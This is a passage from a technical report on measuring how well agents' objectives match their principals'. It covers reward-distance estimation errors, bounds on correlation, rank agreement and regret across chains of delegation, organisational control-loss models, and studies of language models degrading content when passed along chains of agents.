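The models could clearly write better or worse, but their own utilities did not reliably affect the quality of their writing. Zhou and Ackerman conclude that coherent choices are not evidence that a preference motivates a model in other situations. The test may have been harder to pass than it seems, because even the low-ranked outcomes in three of the four areas were lives saved, which a model may value highly in absolute terms (author's own observation). Zhou and Ackerman also note that in work by Slama and colleagues, models' preferences matched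 their donation advice and the requests they refused. A principal can therefore put more weight on elicited utilities when it wants the model to choose or advise than when it wants it to write.

### Errors in estimated reward distances

Even when both reward functions are available, a large environment has too many steps to compare exactly, so one has to estimate the distance from a sample. Skalse and colleagues did this in Reacher, a simulated robot arm that reaches for a target. The true reward depends on the distance to the target, with a penalty for large movements. They used the L2 version of STARC, which runs from 0 to 2, to compare it with four other functions:

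| Reward function | Estimated distance | Expected distance |
|---|---|---|
| True reward with random potential shaping | 0.8968 | 0 |
| True reward with a second, less important target | 1.2570 | small |
| Random function | 1.3778 | about 1.41 |
| Negative of the true reward | 1.706 | 2 |

The order is right, but the first estimate is badly wrong, since shaping doesn't change any preference between policies. Skalse and colleagues suggest that the estimates are too high because the calculation adds up absolute values, which makes all noise positive. This doesn't explain why the estimate for the negative is too low. Independent noise in the two functions could explain both errors, because it pushes the angle between them towards 90° and the distance towards √2, or about 1.41 (author's own derivation). Agents with the same objective will then seem to differ, and opposed agents will seem less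 opposed than they are.

Missing observations cause a different error. A grid of 100 cells has at least 10,000 combinations of a starting cell, an action and a next cell, but an agent that can only move to neighbouring cells will see fewer than 400 of them. EPIC's canonicalisation needs the average reward over all the combinations. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* explains that the usual estimate divides the sum of the observed rewards by the number of steps expected rather than the number observed, which in effect counts every missing reward as zero.

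The paper shows the result in an environment with eight states. It applies random potential shaping to the same reward function 1,000 times and canonicalises the reward for the same step each time. The canonicalised reward should never change, and it doesn't when every step has been observed. But its standard deviation is 2.84 when 33% of the steps are missing and 7.36 when 77% are missing. These deviations are large, since every reward in this example is 1 before shaping.

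The paper's remedy, the Sparsity Resilient Reward Distance (SRRD), averages over the states that follow one another in the data. This leaves some of the shaping, so SRRD adds four more averages to cancel it. If the data include nearly all the steps the agent can ordinarily take, the paper's upper limit on the remaining error is a third of EPIC's and half of DARD's.

In tests with shaped copies of the same reward function, whose true distance is 0, SRRD came closer to 0 than the other measures when observations were sparse. When the agent could move only to adjacent cells, EPIC did little better than comparing the rewards without canonicalising them. Other tests used the distances to identify which agent a reward function came from. SRRD was significantly more accurate than EPIC in 22 of 28 cases and than DARD in 24, but often by only a few percentage points. With hand-written rewards for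 hospital records, for example, SRRD was right 59.2% of the time, compared with 56.5% for EPIC and 57.3% for DARD.

A principal can run the same kind of check before relying on an estimated distance, by adding random shaping to its own reward function and using the data it has to estimate the distance between the original and the shaped copy. If the result is 0.9, as in Reacher, an estimate of 0.9 for its agent is no evidence of misalignment (author's own suggestion).

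## Which measures still hold after several hops of delegation?

Suppose the firm has compared its objective with B's, and B has compared its own with C's, but nobody has compared the firm's with C's. For correlation, Kendall's tau, the distances between objectives and worst-case regret, the two results together limit how misaligned the firm and C can be. Regret at the optimum and conflict scores give no such limit. The limits get weaker with every hop, and they hold only if each comparison covers the same outcomes, with the same weights, in the same environment.

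### Correlation

The correlation between two agents' objectives is the cosine of the angle between their deviation vectors. If A's vector is 26° from B's and B's is 26° from C's, then A's and C's are at most 52° apart. The angle reaches 52° when C's vector departs from B's directly away from A's. If it departs in the opposite direction, A and C may want exactly the same thing.

The post *When is correlation transitive?* derives the limit with algebra. Scale each agent's utilities to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and write ρ for a correlation. Then split A's and C's utilities into a part that follows B's and a remainder that is uncorrelated with B's:

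A = ρ_AB × B + √(1 − ρ_AB²) × (A's remainder)
C = ρ_BC × B + √(1 − ρ_BC²) × (C's remainder)

The correlation between A and C is the average of their product. The terms that multiply B by a remainder average zero, which leaves

ρ_AC = ρ_AB × ρ_BC + √((1 − ρ_AB²)(1 − ρ_BC²)) × (correlation of the two remainders)

Nothing in the two measurements restricts the correlation of the remainders, which can be as low as −1. Therefore

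ρ_AC ≥ ρ_AB × ρ_BC − √((1 − ρ_AB²)(1 − ρ_BC²))

For any values of ρ_AB and ρ_BC, some utilities reach this limit, so it can't be improved without further information. The suppliers also reach it. Their correlations are 0.04 between A and B and 0.99 between B and C, which gives a limit of −0.09, exactly the correlation between A and C. With only three equally weighted options, all the arrows lie in one plane, so two angles can only add or subtract (author's own derivation).

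With more hops, the angles keep adding. If every hop has the same correlation ρ, the limit after n hops is the cosine of n times the angle whose cosine is ρ, until the total reaches 180° and the limit disappears (author's own arithmetic):

| Correlation at each hop | Limit after 2 hops | After 3 hops | After 4 hops | Last hop with a positive limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.62 | 0.22 | −0.23 | 3 |
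| 0.95 | 0.81 | 0.58 | 0.30 | 4 |
| 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.84 | 11 |

At lower correlations, the limit fails within a few hops. The blog post *correlation chains* gives four lists of three numbers: (1, 2, −3), (3, −1, −2), (2, −3, 1) and (−1, −2, 3). If these are four agents' utilities for three options, each agent has a correlation of 0.5 with the next, but the last wants the exact opposite of what the first wants. If each agent's utilities are drawn as an arrow, each hop turns the arrow by 60° in the same direction, so three hops reverse it.

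The post concludes that a chain of n links needs a correlation of at least cos(180°/n) at each link, or about 0.8 for five links. But this only rules out complete opposition before the last link. To guarantee that the two ends are positively correlated, the correlation at every link must exceed cos(90°/n), which is 0.71 for two links, 0.95 for five and 0.99 for ten (author's own derivation).

### Why the product of the correlations is not a guarantee

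*Nearly parallel is nearly transitive* shows that multiplying the correlations along a chain gives a good approximation of the correlation between its ends when every correlation is close to 1, because the error is then a product of two small numbers. The product is also right on average if the agents' departures from one another are unrelated, but the true correlation in a particular chain can be lower than the product.

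Eliaz, Spiegler and Weiss (2020) work out in *Cheating with Models* how far the product can exceed the true correlation. They imagine an analyst who wants two variables to look strongly correlated and can choose the variables that link them. For example, a drug company can't yet observe how the dose of a new drug affects ten-year survival. It can observe how the dose affects a blood marker, and it knows from past experience how that marker relates to survival. If it has many markers to choose from, it can pick the one that gives the largest product.

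If the two ends of a two-link chain are uncorrelated, the squares of the two link correlations can't add up to more than 1, so the product of the correlations is at most 0.5. It reaches 0.5 when the middle variable is an equal mix of the two ends. The largest possible product is 0.65 with three links and 0.73 with four. As the chain grows, the maximum approaches 1 whatever the true correlation between the ends is.

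In health data from the World Health Organization, Eliaz and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.05 across countries between urban population and deaths from liver cancer. The product of the two variables' correlations with coal consumption, which links them, is 0.43.

An intermediary in a delegation chain can play the same role as the blood marker. A broker whose objective is an equal mix of its client's and its subcontractor's has a correlation of 0.71 with each, even if the client's and subcontractor's objectives are uncorrelated. If each of ten hops turns the objective 18° in the same direction, every agent has a correlation of 0.95 with the next and the product of the ten correlations is 0.61, yet the first and last agents are fully opposed (author's own arithmetic). Someone who selects the intermediaries can therefore make a chain look much better aligned than it is.

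### Rankings

For Kendall's tau, the quantity that adds is the share of pairs of options on which two agents disagree. Suppose A prefers x to y and C prefers y to x. If neither agent is indifferent, B must side with one of them and disagree with the other. So every pair that divides A from C also divides A from B or B from C, and the share of disagreements between A and C can't exceed the sum of the shares at the two hops. Tau is one minus twice that share, which gives

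tau_AC ≥ tau_AB + tau_BC − 1

This limit is the author's own derivation. The supplier example reaches it. A and B disagree about y and z, B and C disagree about x and y, and A and C disagree about both pairs. When the taus for A and B and for B and C are both 0.33, the lowest possible tau for A and C is −0.33, which is the actual value here.

This limit cannot be improved when there are many options. *Compatibility and attainability of matrices of correlation-based measures of concordance* (2018) proves that the taus within any group of continuous variables are also the correlations within some group of fair coins. Each coin can represent which option an agent prefers in a randomly drawn pair. *Matrix compatibility and correlation mixture representation of generalized Gini's gamma* (2020) reports a later result by McNeil and colleagues that the converse also holds, so rankings can show any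 pattern of agreement that coins can. That includes the worst case, in which each hop adds disagreement about a new set of pairs.

With a tau of 0.9 at each hop, neighbours disagree about 5% of pairs. After four hops the disagreement is at most 20%, so tau is at least 0.6, and tau is guaranteed to stay positive for nine hops. A correlation of 0.9 at each hop guarantees a positive correlation for only three. But a tau of 0.9 is harder to achieve than a correlation of 0.9, so the longer guarantee doesn't make tau the better measure. If two agents' utilities follow a joint normal distribution, the share of pairs they disagree about is the angle between their arrows divided by 180°. A correlation of 0.9 then corresponds to a tau of only 0.71, and the lower bounds on both measures turn negative at the fourth hop (author's own arithmetic).

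The argument fails when agents can be indifferent between options. An agent that is indifferent between x and y doesn't disagree with anyone about them, so it can sit between two agents with opposite preferences. We can fix this by counting half a disagreement whenever one agent is indifferent and the other isn't. If the first agent in a chain prefers x, the second is indifferent and the third prefers y, the two halves add up to the whole disagreement between the first and third (author's own derivation).

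### Distances between objectives

The triangle inequality says that the distance from A to C is at most the distance from A to B plus the distance from B to C. Gleave and colleagues prove it for EPIC, and Skalse and colleagues prove it for every STARC distance. It also holds for one minus individual alignment, the measure from delegation games, because Sourbut and colleagues define this quantity as half a distance between normalised utilities. Individual alignment is 0.31 between A and B and 0.93 between B and C, so the shortfalls from 1 are 0.69 and 0.07. They add up to 0.76, so the alignment between A and C must be at least 0.24. The actual value is 0.26 (author's own arithmetic).

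Gleave and colleagues suggest using the inequality when the true reward function takes a lot of effort to consult. One can learn a proxy once, within a known EPIC distance of the true reward, and then compare each new reward function with the proxy. The new function's distance to the true reward is at most its distance to the proxy plus the proxy's distance to the true reward. In effect, this is a chain with two hops. They also suggest grouping learned reward functions that lie close together and examining one from each group in detail, since their bound on regret means that some of what one learns about it also applies to the others.

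The triangle inequality also extends Sourbut and colleagues' limit on a principal's loss to a chain. That limit depends on the individual alignment between the first principal and the agent who acts, and the shortfalls along the chain give a lower limit for that alignment. For a single choice by a perfectly competent last agent, using the L2 norm, the first principal loses at most four times the size of its own utility function times the sum of the shortfalls. With an alignment of 0.99 at each of four hops, the firm would lose at most 11% of its utility range. With 0.9 at each hop, the formula gives 113%, which is uninformative because the loss can't exceed 100% of the range (author's own application).

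EPIC's own bound on regret carries over in the same way, with the sum of the distances replacing the single distance. The reference distribution only has to cover the optimal policies of the first principal and the last agent, because the agents in between never act (author's own derivation).

Adding distances is safe but wasteful. For a single choice, a correlation of 0.9 corresponds to an EPIC distance of 0.224. If we add this up over the hops and convert the total back into a correlation, we get a weaker limit than the angles give (author's own arithmetic):

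| Hops, each with a correlation of 0.9 | Limit from adding angles | Limit from adding EPIC distances |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.62 | 0.60 |
| 3 | 0.22 | 0.10 |
| 4 | −0.23 | −0.60 |
| 5 | −0.63 | none |

If we scale all the arrows to length 1, their tips lie on a sphere. The angle between two arrows is the distance between their tips along the surface, while the EPIC distance is half the length of the straight line between the tips. Adding EPIC distances along a chain overestimates how far apart the first and last tips can be, because each straight line has to end on the surface, so consecutive lines can't point in the same direction. Converting each distance d into the angle 2 × arcsin(d), adding the angles, and converting the total back avoids this overestimate.

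This conversion needs care when an agent is indifferent to everything, because such an agent has no arrow. STARC with the L2 norm puts it at distance 1 from every agent with preferences, which would convert to 60°. Two hops of 60° add up to 120°, but an indifferent agent can sit between two exact opposites, which are 180° apart (author's own observation). Skalse and colleagues mention a version that avoids this problem by using the angle itself as the distance and placing an indifferent agent at 90° from every agent with preferences. This version is also a STARC distance, so their guarantees for tasks of many steps apply to it.

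One minus the correlation can be larger between the ends of a chain than the sum of its values at each hop. *Quasi-Triangle Inequality for Absolute Correlation Distance* (Dubrovskiy, 2022) studies a close relative, one minus the absolute value of the correlation. When two hops of 45° put the ends 90° apart, this measure is 0.29 at each hop but 1 between the ends. Dubrovskiy proves that, for two hops, the value between the ends is never more than twice the sum, and that no smaller factor always holds. This measure is unsuitable for alignment because the absolute value makes exact opposites count as identical. Without the absolute value, the sum has to be multiplied by the number of hops to give a valid limit. For four hops with a correlation of 0.9 each, the limit is 4 × 0.4 = 1.6, so the correlation between the ends is at least −0.6, the same limit as EPIC's (author's own derivation).

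### Regret

Most of the limits so far apply to how similar the first and last agents are, not to how much the first one can lose. Regret measures that loss, but not every kind of regret carries over from one hop to the next.

Regret at the optimum can be small at every hop and still be as large as possible across the chain. It is 0 for the firm (A) when B gets its favourite and 0.05 for B when C gets its favourite, but 1 for A when C gets its favourite. The first figure depends only on how much the firm likes x, which B would choose, and not on how much it likes y, which C would choose. Reducing the regret at the second hop doesn't help. If B valued y at 0.9999 instead of 0.95, its regret under C would fall to 0.0001, and the firm would still get its worst supplier. Only a regret of exactly 0 at every hop guarantees a regret of 0 at the end, because every favourite of the last agent is then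 also a favourite of the first (author's own derivation).

The expected gain from delegating also fails to hold over several hops, for the same reason. B gains by passing the job to C if C's help saves B work worth more than 5% of B's range. The firm, which gained by hiring B, loses everything when B does this (author's own example).

The problem disappears if each comparison covers all the options and not just the favourite. If everyone's utilities are on a common scale and neighbours in the chain differ by at most e on any option, the differences add up, so the first and last agents differ by at most the sum of the e's. By the 2e argument, the first principal loses at most twice that sum. For example, if the firm's utilities run from 0 to 1 and each agent is within 0.01 of the next, the firm can lose at most 8% of its range over four hops and 20% over ten. For tasks with many steps, one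 adds the differences in reward per step and divides by one minus the discount factor, as with a single hop (author's own derivation).

Worst-case regret also carries over. The proof uses the constants U and L from the soundness and completeness of STARC distances. Start with the first principal and the last agent:

regret of the first under the last
≤ U × (distance between first and last)
≤ U × (sum of the distances at the hops)
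≤ (U/L) × (sum of the regrets at the hops)

The middle step uses the triangle inequality. The last step assumes that every agent before the last has a nonzero range, because regret is measured as a share of that range. The factor U/L appears only once, however long the chain is (this report's derivation from Skalse and colleagues' theorems). If it applied at every hop, a factor of 3 would grow to 59,049 over ten hops.

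The theorems don't say how large U/L is, but a suitable choice of distance makes it 2 in every environment. Scale each agent's expected return so that its best and worst policies are 1 apart. For every policy, subtract B's scaled return from A's, and let the distance be the gap between the largest and smallest result. Skalse and colleagues prove that the gap between the best and worst return is a norm for canonicalised reward functions, so this is a STARC distance. The two constants then follow (author's own derivation):

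- U is 1. When B accepts a change of policy, B's return doesn't fall. Any fall in A's return therefore shows up as a fall in the difference between them, which can't exceed the distance.
- L is 1/2. Let W be A's worst-case regret under B. The result that worst-case regret equals 2e after the best rescaling holds for policies too, so some multiple of B's return follows A's with a difference that varies by only W. Since both returns have a range of 1, that multiple can't be further than W from 1. Changing it to 1 adds at most another W, so the distance is at most 2W.

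For the suppliers, this distance is 1.45 between A and B, 0.15 between B and C, and 1.5 between A and C. The corresponding worst-case regrets are 0.975, 0.145 and 1, each between half the distance and the full distance.

When regrets are small, the same reasoning gives a tighter limit. For the whole chain, (1 + worst-case regret) is at most the product of (1 + regret) for each hop (author's own derivation), so the limit grows like compound interest. With 5% regret at each hop, it is 10% after two hops, 22% after four and 63% after ten. A total loss becomes possible at the fifteenth hop. The simpler limit, with its factor of 2, gives 20%, 40% and 100% after two, four and ten hops.

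None of this protects the firm in the supplier example, because its worst-case regret under B is already 0.975. C only has to propose one of the damaging changes that B would accept.

### Conflict scores

The conflict score between A and C can be 1 even when the scores between A and B and between B and C are both 0. Kierans and colleagues don't require two goals to be compatible just because each is compatible with a third. Requiring this would mean misjudging some pairs of goals. Suppose A wants to spend less than 10,000 dollars on parts, C wants to spend more than that, and B only wants delivery by Friday. B's goal is compatible with each of the others, but A's and C's goals can't both be met (author's own example).

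An agent with no goal in the area has the same effect, because a chain can pass through it from one goal to its opposite. Measuring worst-case regret would reveal the problem at the first hop, because an agent that doesn't care what happens will accept any change, so its principal's worst-case regret is 1.

Low weights cause a milder version of the problem. Kierans and colleagues treat a weight of zero as having no goal, and a small weight has nearly the same effect. This is why A and C could score 0.34 even though A and B score 0.23 and B and C score 0.02. C wants y and B wants x, but B hardly cares, so the score for that hop is low even though the firm cares very much.

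Using the first principal's weights at every hop fixes the problem. If the goals in each area are mutually exclusive and every agent has one goal per area, then the share of areas in which two agents' goals differ, weighted by each area's importance to the firm, obeys the triangle inequality. The firm's weights are 1 for the choice between x and y, and 0.5 for each of the other two choices. A and B differ only over y and z, which is 25% of the total weight. B and C differ only over x and y, which is 50%. A and C differ over both, or 75% (author's own derivation). By the firm's weights, the second hop is the worse of the two, although it looked nearly perfect under B and C's own weights.

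### The same outcomes, weights and environment

Every limit above assumes that the agents are points in a single space. If the comparison between A and B uses one reference distribution and the comparison between B and C uses another, the two results are distances in different spaces and cannot be meaningfully added.

Suppose the firm buys pens from p or q and bolts from r or s. The agents value the four possible orders as follows:

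| | pens from p | pens from q | bolts from r | bolts from s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, the firm | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| B, the buying agent | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| C, the sub-agent | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The firm checks B mainly on pens, with 49% of the weight on each of the first two orders and 1% on each of the others, and finds a correlation of 0.96. B checks C mainly on bolts, with the weights reversed, and also finds a correlation of 0.96. If both figures came from the same distribution, the correlation between A and C would have to be at least 0.84, but A and C are exact opposites. With equal weight on all four orders, the correlation at each hop is 0, which corresponds to an angle of 90°, and the two angles add up to the 180° between A and C (author's own example).

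This could easily happen, since each principal tends to check its agent on the work it knows. With EPIC, the distribution used for canonicalisation has to stay the same along the chain too.

If the measure depends on the environment, the environment has to stay the same too. Suppose B and C have the same objective. Both want what A wants, but they also want the generous compensation they receive when a delivery goes missing. In a market where every delivery arrives, the STARC distance between A and B is 0, and the distance between B and C is 0 in any market. If C then buys in a market with unreliable couriers, it will pick the courier that loses the most parcels, even though both distances were 0 in the first market (author's own example).

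STARC should therefore be computed using the last agent's environment at every hop, including when comparing the firm with B, even if B will never work there. The discount factor and the distribution of starting states should also match across hops. EPIC doesn't need the transition probabilities, but its guarantee is weaker.

### When an agent hands on only part of the job

Agents seldom pass on a whole job. Suppose B chooses the supplier itself and asks C to decide only whether to inspect the parts. There are now four possible outcomes (author's own example):

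| | good supplier, inspected | good supplier, not inspected | poor supplier, inspected | poor supplier, not inspected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, the firm | 1 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0 |
| B, the buying agent | 0.95 | 1 | 0 | 0.05 |

With equal weights, the correlation between A and B is 0.96. They agree about suppliers, which matter most to both, but disagree about inspections, which B finds slightly annoying. C also dislikes inspections and has no opinion on anything else. B checks C on the task it plans to delegate, which is deciding whether to inspect. Both prefer not to, so their correlation is 1. A prefers to inspect, so its correlation with C on that decision is −1. The correlations of 0.96 and 1 therefore don't guarantee a correlation of at least 0.96 between A and C.

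The first comparison covers the whole job, and the second covers only part of it. The limit holds again if we describe each of C's options by the complete outcome it leads to for the firm and compare all the agents over those outcomes. If B has chosen the good supplier, C decides between the first two columns of the table. Over those columns, A and B have a correlation of −1 and B and C have a correlation of 1, which correctly implies a correlation of −1 between A and C.

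The firm can then measure its loss as a share of its range for the whole job. An inspection is worth 0.2 to the firm, so C can cause a loss of at most 20% of that range. This is more useful than a correlation of −1, which would be the same even if inspections were worth almost nothing. If B hasn't chosen the supplier yet, the firm should repeat the calculation for each supplier B might choose and use the largest loss.

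One could instead compare B and C over all four outcomes. The limit would hold again, but the correlation between B and C would be only 0.05, because C doesn't care which supplier B chooses (author's own arithmetic). C's indifference would lower the correlation even though C never makes that choice.

If B divides the job among several sub-agents and the firm's utility is the sum of the parts' contributions, the possible losses from the parts add up. But the parts often interact, as when a bolt that makes up 1% of a machine's cost ruins the whole machine. The firm then has to consider what the sub-agents can bring about together, because adding up their separate losses can greatly underestimate the total (author's own observation).

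### Errors in the measurements

All these limits use the true values at each hop, but principals only have estimates. If each estimated distance may be too low by some amount, their sum may be too low by the total of those amounts, so the guarantee holds only if one adds that total to the sum.

Estimates that are too high do less harm, but they can make the limit useless. In Skalse and colleagues' Reacher experiment, the estimated distance between two equivalent reward functions was about 0.9 on a scale that ends at 2. Over three hops, that error adds up to about 2.7, so the limit would not rule out complete opposition between the first and last of four agents who all want exactly the same thing (this report's calculation).

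Sampling has a similar effect on correlations. If two agents' utilities for 100 randomly drawn outcomes have a correlation of 0.9, the true correlation could easily be as low as 0.855. If it is that low at each of three hops, the lowest possible correlation between the first and last agents is −0.07, compared with 0.22 if it is 0.9 at each hop. If the lower limit for each hop is wrong 2.5% of the time, the probability that at least one of the three is wrong can be as high as 7.5%.

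Some of this is avoidable if all the agents in the chain evaluate the same 100 outcomes, because the angles within that sample then add just as they would for any other reference distribution. The correlation between the two ends of the chain is at least 0.22 within the sample, and sampling error has to be allowed for only once, which reduces the lower limit to about 0.02 (author's own arithmetic, using the standard approximation for normally distributed utilities). Using the same outcomes also keeps the reference distribution the same at every hop. If the agents are willing to show the firm their answers, the firm can compare its own utilities directly with the last agent's and doesn't have to infer the correlation from the chain.

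## Does misalignment in fact grow with each hop?

If each agent departs from its principal in its own unrelated way, misalignment grows with each hop, but much more slowly than in the worst case. With a correlation of 0.9 at each of four hops, the correlation between the first and last agents' objectives could be as low as −0.23, but on average it would be 0.66. Real agents' departures may be related, though. Recent experiments with groups of AI agents don't settle whether misalignment grows with each hop, because they measure what the agents pass on or do rather than their objectives.

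### When correlations multiply

The earlier formula for the correlation between A and C reduces to the product of the correlations at the two hops if A's and C's differences from B are uncorrelated. With four hops of 0.9 each, the correlation between the first and last agents is 0.9⁴ ≈ 0.66, provided that each new difference is also uncorrelated with all the earlier ones.

*When is correlation transitive?* proves that if we know only the correlations at the hops, the average correlation between the ends of the chain is their product. Each way C could differ from B is as likely as the opposite way, and the two cancel in the average.

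Individual chains can still end up far from that average. With three equally weighted options, a hop with a correlation of 0.9 turns the agent's arrow by 26° one way or the other. If the direction is random each time, one chain in eight turns the same way at all four hops and ends with a correlation of −0.23 with the first agent's objective. Half of the chains end at 0.62, and the other three eighths return to exactly what the first agent wants. No chain ends at the average of 0.66. With 100 options, the arrows can turn in many more directions and the turns seldom line up, so about 95% of chains end between 0.57 and 0.74 (author's own arithmetic).

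If the options' utilities follow a joint normal distribution, these correlations also measure how much the principal gains. With a correlation of 0.66, a principal who lets the last agent choose gains, on average, 66% as much over a random pick as it would by choosing its own favourite (author's own derivation). This relationship doesn't hold in the earlier example with 100 options, where one extreme option led to a total loss despite a correlation of 0.94.

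If all the agents share a bias, the correlation between the first and last is lower than the product of the correlations at each hop. Suppose the firm doesn't care about paperwork, B dislikes it a little, C dislikes it more, and D dislikes it more still. If each has a correlation of 0.9 with the one before and they differ in no other way, the correlation between the firm and D is 0.22, while the product is 0.73. Opposite errors cancel. If B cares more about speed than the firm does, and C cares less about it than B does by the same amount, C wants exactly what the firm wants. With a correlation of 0.9 at each hop, the product is 0.81, but the correlation between the firm and C is 1 (author's own example).

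Extra hops do not increase misalignment if the agents share an objective. If B, C and D are copies of one system with one fixed objective, the correlation is 0.9 at the first hop and 1 at the other two, so the correlation between the firm's objective and D's is still 0.9. Drift along a chain comes from agents that each change their instructions in the same direction.

A firm that can directly measure its correlation with the last agent can compare the result with the product of the correlations at each hop. According to *When is correlation transitive?*, a correlation well above the product is some evidence of a common factor. For example, the last agent may have seen the firm's original order. A correlation well below the product suggests that several agents share a bias (author's own inference).

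Multiplying success rates can also mislead. *Evaluating LLMs on Conversational Text-to-SQL under Chain Ambiguity and Intent Drift* (2026) tested 12 language models on turning conversations into database queries. Some conversations contained a series of ambiguities, some had a user who changed their mind, and some had both. If the two difficulties had caused failures independently, the models would have got about 13% of the queries right when they faced both. They did 10 to 13 percentage points better, because the two difficulties mostly caused failures on the same samples.

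### A fixed loss at every hop

Economists applied the same multiplication to human organisations long before anyone applied it to AI agents. Williamson (1967), in *Hierarchical Control and Optimum Firm Size*, defined control as the fraction α of a superior's intentions that a subordinate satisfies. van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn (2015), in *The inevitability and irreversibility of organizational uncontrollability*, set out his model. In a firm with n levels, an instruction passes through n − 1 hops, and the share of intentions lost is

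1 − α^(n−1)

The fraction can also differ between hops. If 90% of a director's instructions reach the manager intact, and 95% of those reach the worker intact, then the worker receives 85.5% of the director's instructions intact.

Williamson took the idea from experiments by the psychologist Frederic Bartlett, who had people pass a story or a drawing along a line. In one case, 18 people each copied the previous person's drawing, and an owl turned into a cat. Williamson pointed out that firms would lose control in this way even if everybody wanted the same thing, and would lose more control if people's goals differed. His α therefore combines misunderstanding with misalignment.

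He used the model to explain why firms don't grow without limit. If every manager supervises s people, an extra level multiplies the number of workers by s but output by only αs. With α at 0.9, each new level reduces output per worker by 10% (author's own arithmetic), and eventually another level costs more than it earns.

Darapaneni, Padmaja and Gnana Chaithra (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, apply the formula to chains of AI agents. If each hop loses 3% of the principal's intent, the chain has lost 14.1% after five hops and 26.3% after ten. The 3% is assumed rather than measured, and the book labels the result a conceptual model with declared parameters.

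According to the book, intent gets lost even though an artificial agent has no interests of its own, for three reasons: nobody can write down an objective completely, the agent acts on information the principal never sees, and the principal sees the results but not the steps behind them. Darapaneni and colleagues recommend that no agent pass on more authority than it received, and that at least one agent in the chain check its work against an independent source.

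It is not quite clear what the 3% means. The book introduces it as the probability that a hop fails to preserve the principal's intent, then treats it as the share of intent lost at each hop. After five hops, the first reading implies that about one job in seven goes wrong, while the second implies that every job loses about 14% of the intent. Under the second reading, the effect depends heavily on which part is lost. For example, a buying agent that keeps the price, quantity and delivery date but loses the requirement that the parts be safe has preserved most of its instructions, yet could buy unsafe parts (author's own example).

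The formula also describes an average chain, not the worst one. If we read 97% as the correlation at each hop, the product is 0.86 after five hops and 0.74 after ten, but the correlation between the first and last agents could be as low as 0.34 after five hops and −0.77 after ten (author's own arithmetic).

### Can a later agent repair the damage?

Williamson assumed that losses accumulate and that nothing systematically offsets them. Marris and Mueller (1980) argued instead that errors grow in proportion to the number of levels and that good monitoring can correct them. Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn reject both claims, arguing that a 3% loss can only affect what is still correct and that no copy can be more faithful than the original.

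The first disagreement matters little for short chains with small losses. Adding a 3% loss per hop gives a total loss of 15% after five hops and 30% after ten, while compounding it gives 14.1% and 26.3%. On the second point, van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn are right about the original, but a later copy can be more faithful than an earlier one if the person making it can consult the original (author's own observation).

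*Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (2026) provides evidence for this. It tested six language models in chains where each agent leaves a note for its successor. All six lost progress at the handoffs, and a chain of eight agents got only as far as a single agent did in about four "lives". Most of the loss arose because each agent wrote its note from the previous note. When the writer could also read the record, most of the lost progress came back. The limited length of the notes caused only part of the loss, and changing agents did not cause it.

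Errors can also cancel out by chance. *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy* (2026) proves that when an agent's vote passes through a chain of independent, imperfect steps, its bias towards one answer shrinks by the same factor at each step. Suppose each hop has a 3% chance of flipping a yes-or-no answer. After ten hops, the last agent has the right answer 77% of the time, slightly more than the 74% in Williamson's model, because some flips reverse earlier ones (author's own arithmetic). The paper concludes that passing information along a chain helps only if some of the steps add new evidence, for example by looking something up or verifying it.

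The loss per hop can also change over time. In a simulation by van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn, a manager with poor information asks poor questions and gets worse information back. In eight of ten runs, control collapsed suddenly within 100 rounds of decisions. But the first version of their model, in which answer quality was proportional to question quality, produced no collapse. The collapse appeared only when they assumed that distortion grows faster as information gets worse. They say that the model doesn't prove anything.

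### How much do language models lose?

Measured losses differ widely between models and tasks, and they don't always follow Williamson's formula. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (2026) gave documents to 19 language models and tracked how much damage they did over 20 interactions. The table compares the scores of one model, OSS 120B, with what a constant loss would predict from the first two interactions (predictions are the author's own arithmetic):

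| Interactions | Measured score | Constant loss |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 73.1 | 73.1 |
| 4 | 52.4 | 53.4 |
| 8 | 28.3 | 28.6 |
| 12 | 22.2 | 15.3 |
| 20 | 19.2 | 4.4 |

The constant loss fits very well for eight interactions, then greatly overestimates the damage. Perhaps the model damages the fragile parts of a document first and leaves the sturdier ones intact (author's own inference). The best models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude 4.6 Opus and GPT 5.4, did much better, degrading documents by an average of 25% over 20 interactions, or about 1.4% per interaction if the loss was constant (author's own arithmetic). The subject mattered too, since 17 of the 19 models handled Python code without any loss.

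*LLM as a Broken Telephone* (2025) had language models translate documents into other languages and back again, and found that distortion accumulated as the chain got longer. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2025) repeated an earlier experiment in which 15 agents, instructed to be as accurate as possible, retold a message in turn. Without that instruction, the message changed significantly faster. *Faithful, Not Corrective* (2026) argues that results from a single exchange don't carry over to relays, because a relay depends on how faithfully each agent copies rather than how well it writes.

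All of this concerns how well content is preserved. An agent that receives a garbled order may serve its principal badly even though it wants exactly what the principal wants. Williamson's α would fall, but the correlation between the agent's and the principal's objectives would still be 1.

### Several agents side by side

In a chain of delegation, the last agent controls the outcome. A principal who instead consults several agents side by side may benefit from their disagreements. *Emergent Alignment via Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026) studies a user who talks to several AI models, each with its own objective, and then makes the decision herself.

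Their measure of misalignment applies to the whole group of models. The group has a misalignment error of ε if some weighted average of the models' utilities, plus a constant, differs from the user's utility by at most ε for every action and every state of the world. The weights can't be negative and must add up to 1.

In the paper's example, a doctor consults medical models sponsored by drug companies. Each model's utility includes good treatment for patients but also a bias towards its sponsor's drug. One company's gain from this bias is a loss to the others. If all the relevant companies take part, the biases cancel when the models' utilities are averaged, and the average exactly equals the doctor's utility. The error is then 0, although each model on its own may be badly misaligned.

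Collina and colleagues prove that in any Nash equilibrium between the models, the user does almost as well as she would with a single, perfectly aligned model. She loses at most 2ε. The simplest version of the theorem assumes that a perfectly aligned model could lead her to her best action. The proof then has three steps:

1. Suppose one of the models started to advise the user as a perfectly aligned model would. She would take her best action, whichever model had made the switch.
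2. In equilibrium, no model gains by switching, so the weighted average of their utilities doesn't rise either.
3. The user's utility is within ε of that average before and after the switch, so the switch could improve her result by at most 2ε.

This is the 2e argument with a group of agents instead of a single one. The user doesn't need to know the weights.

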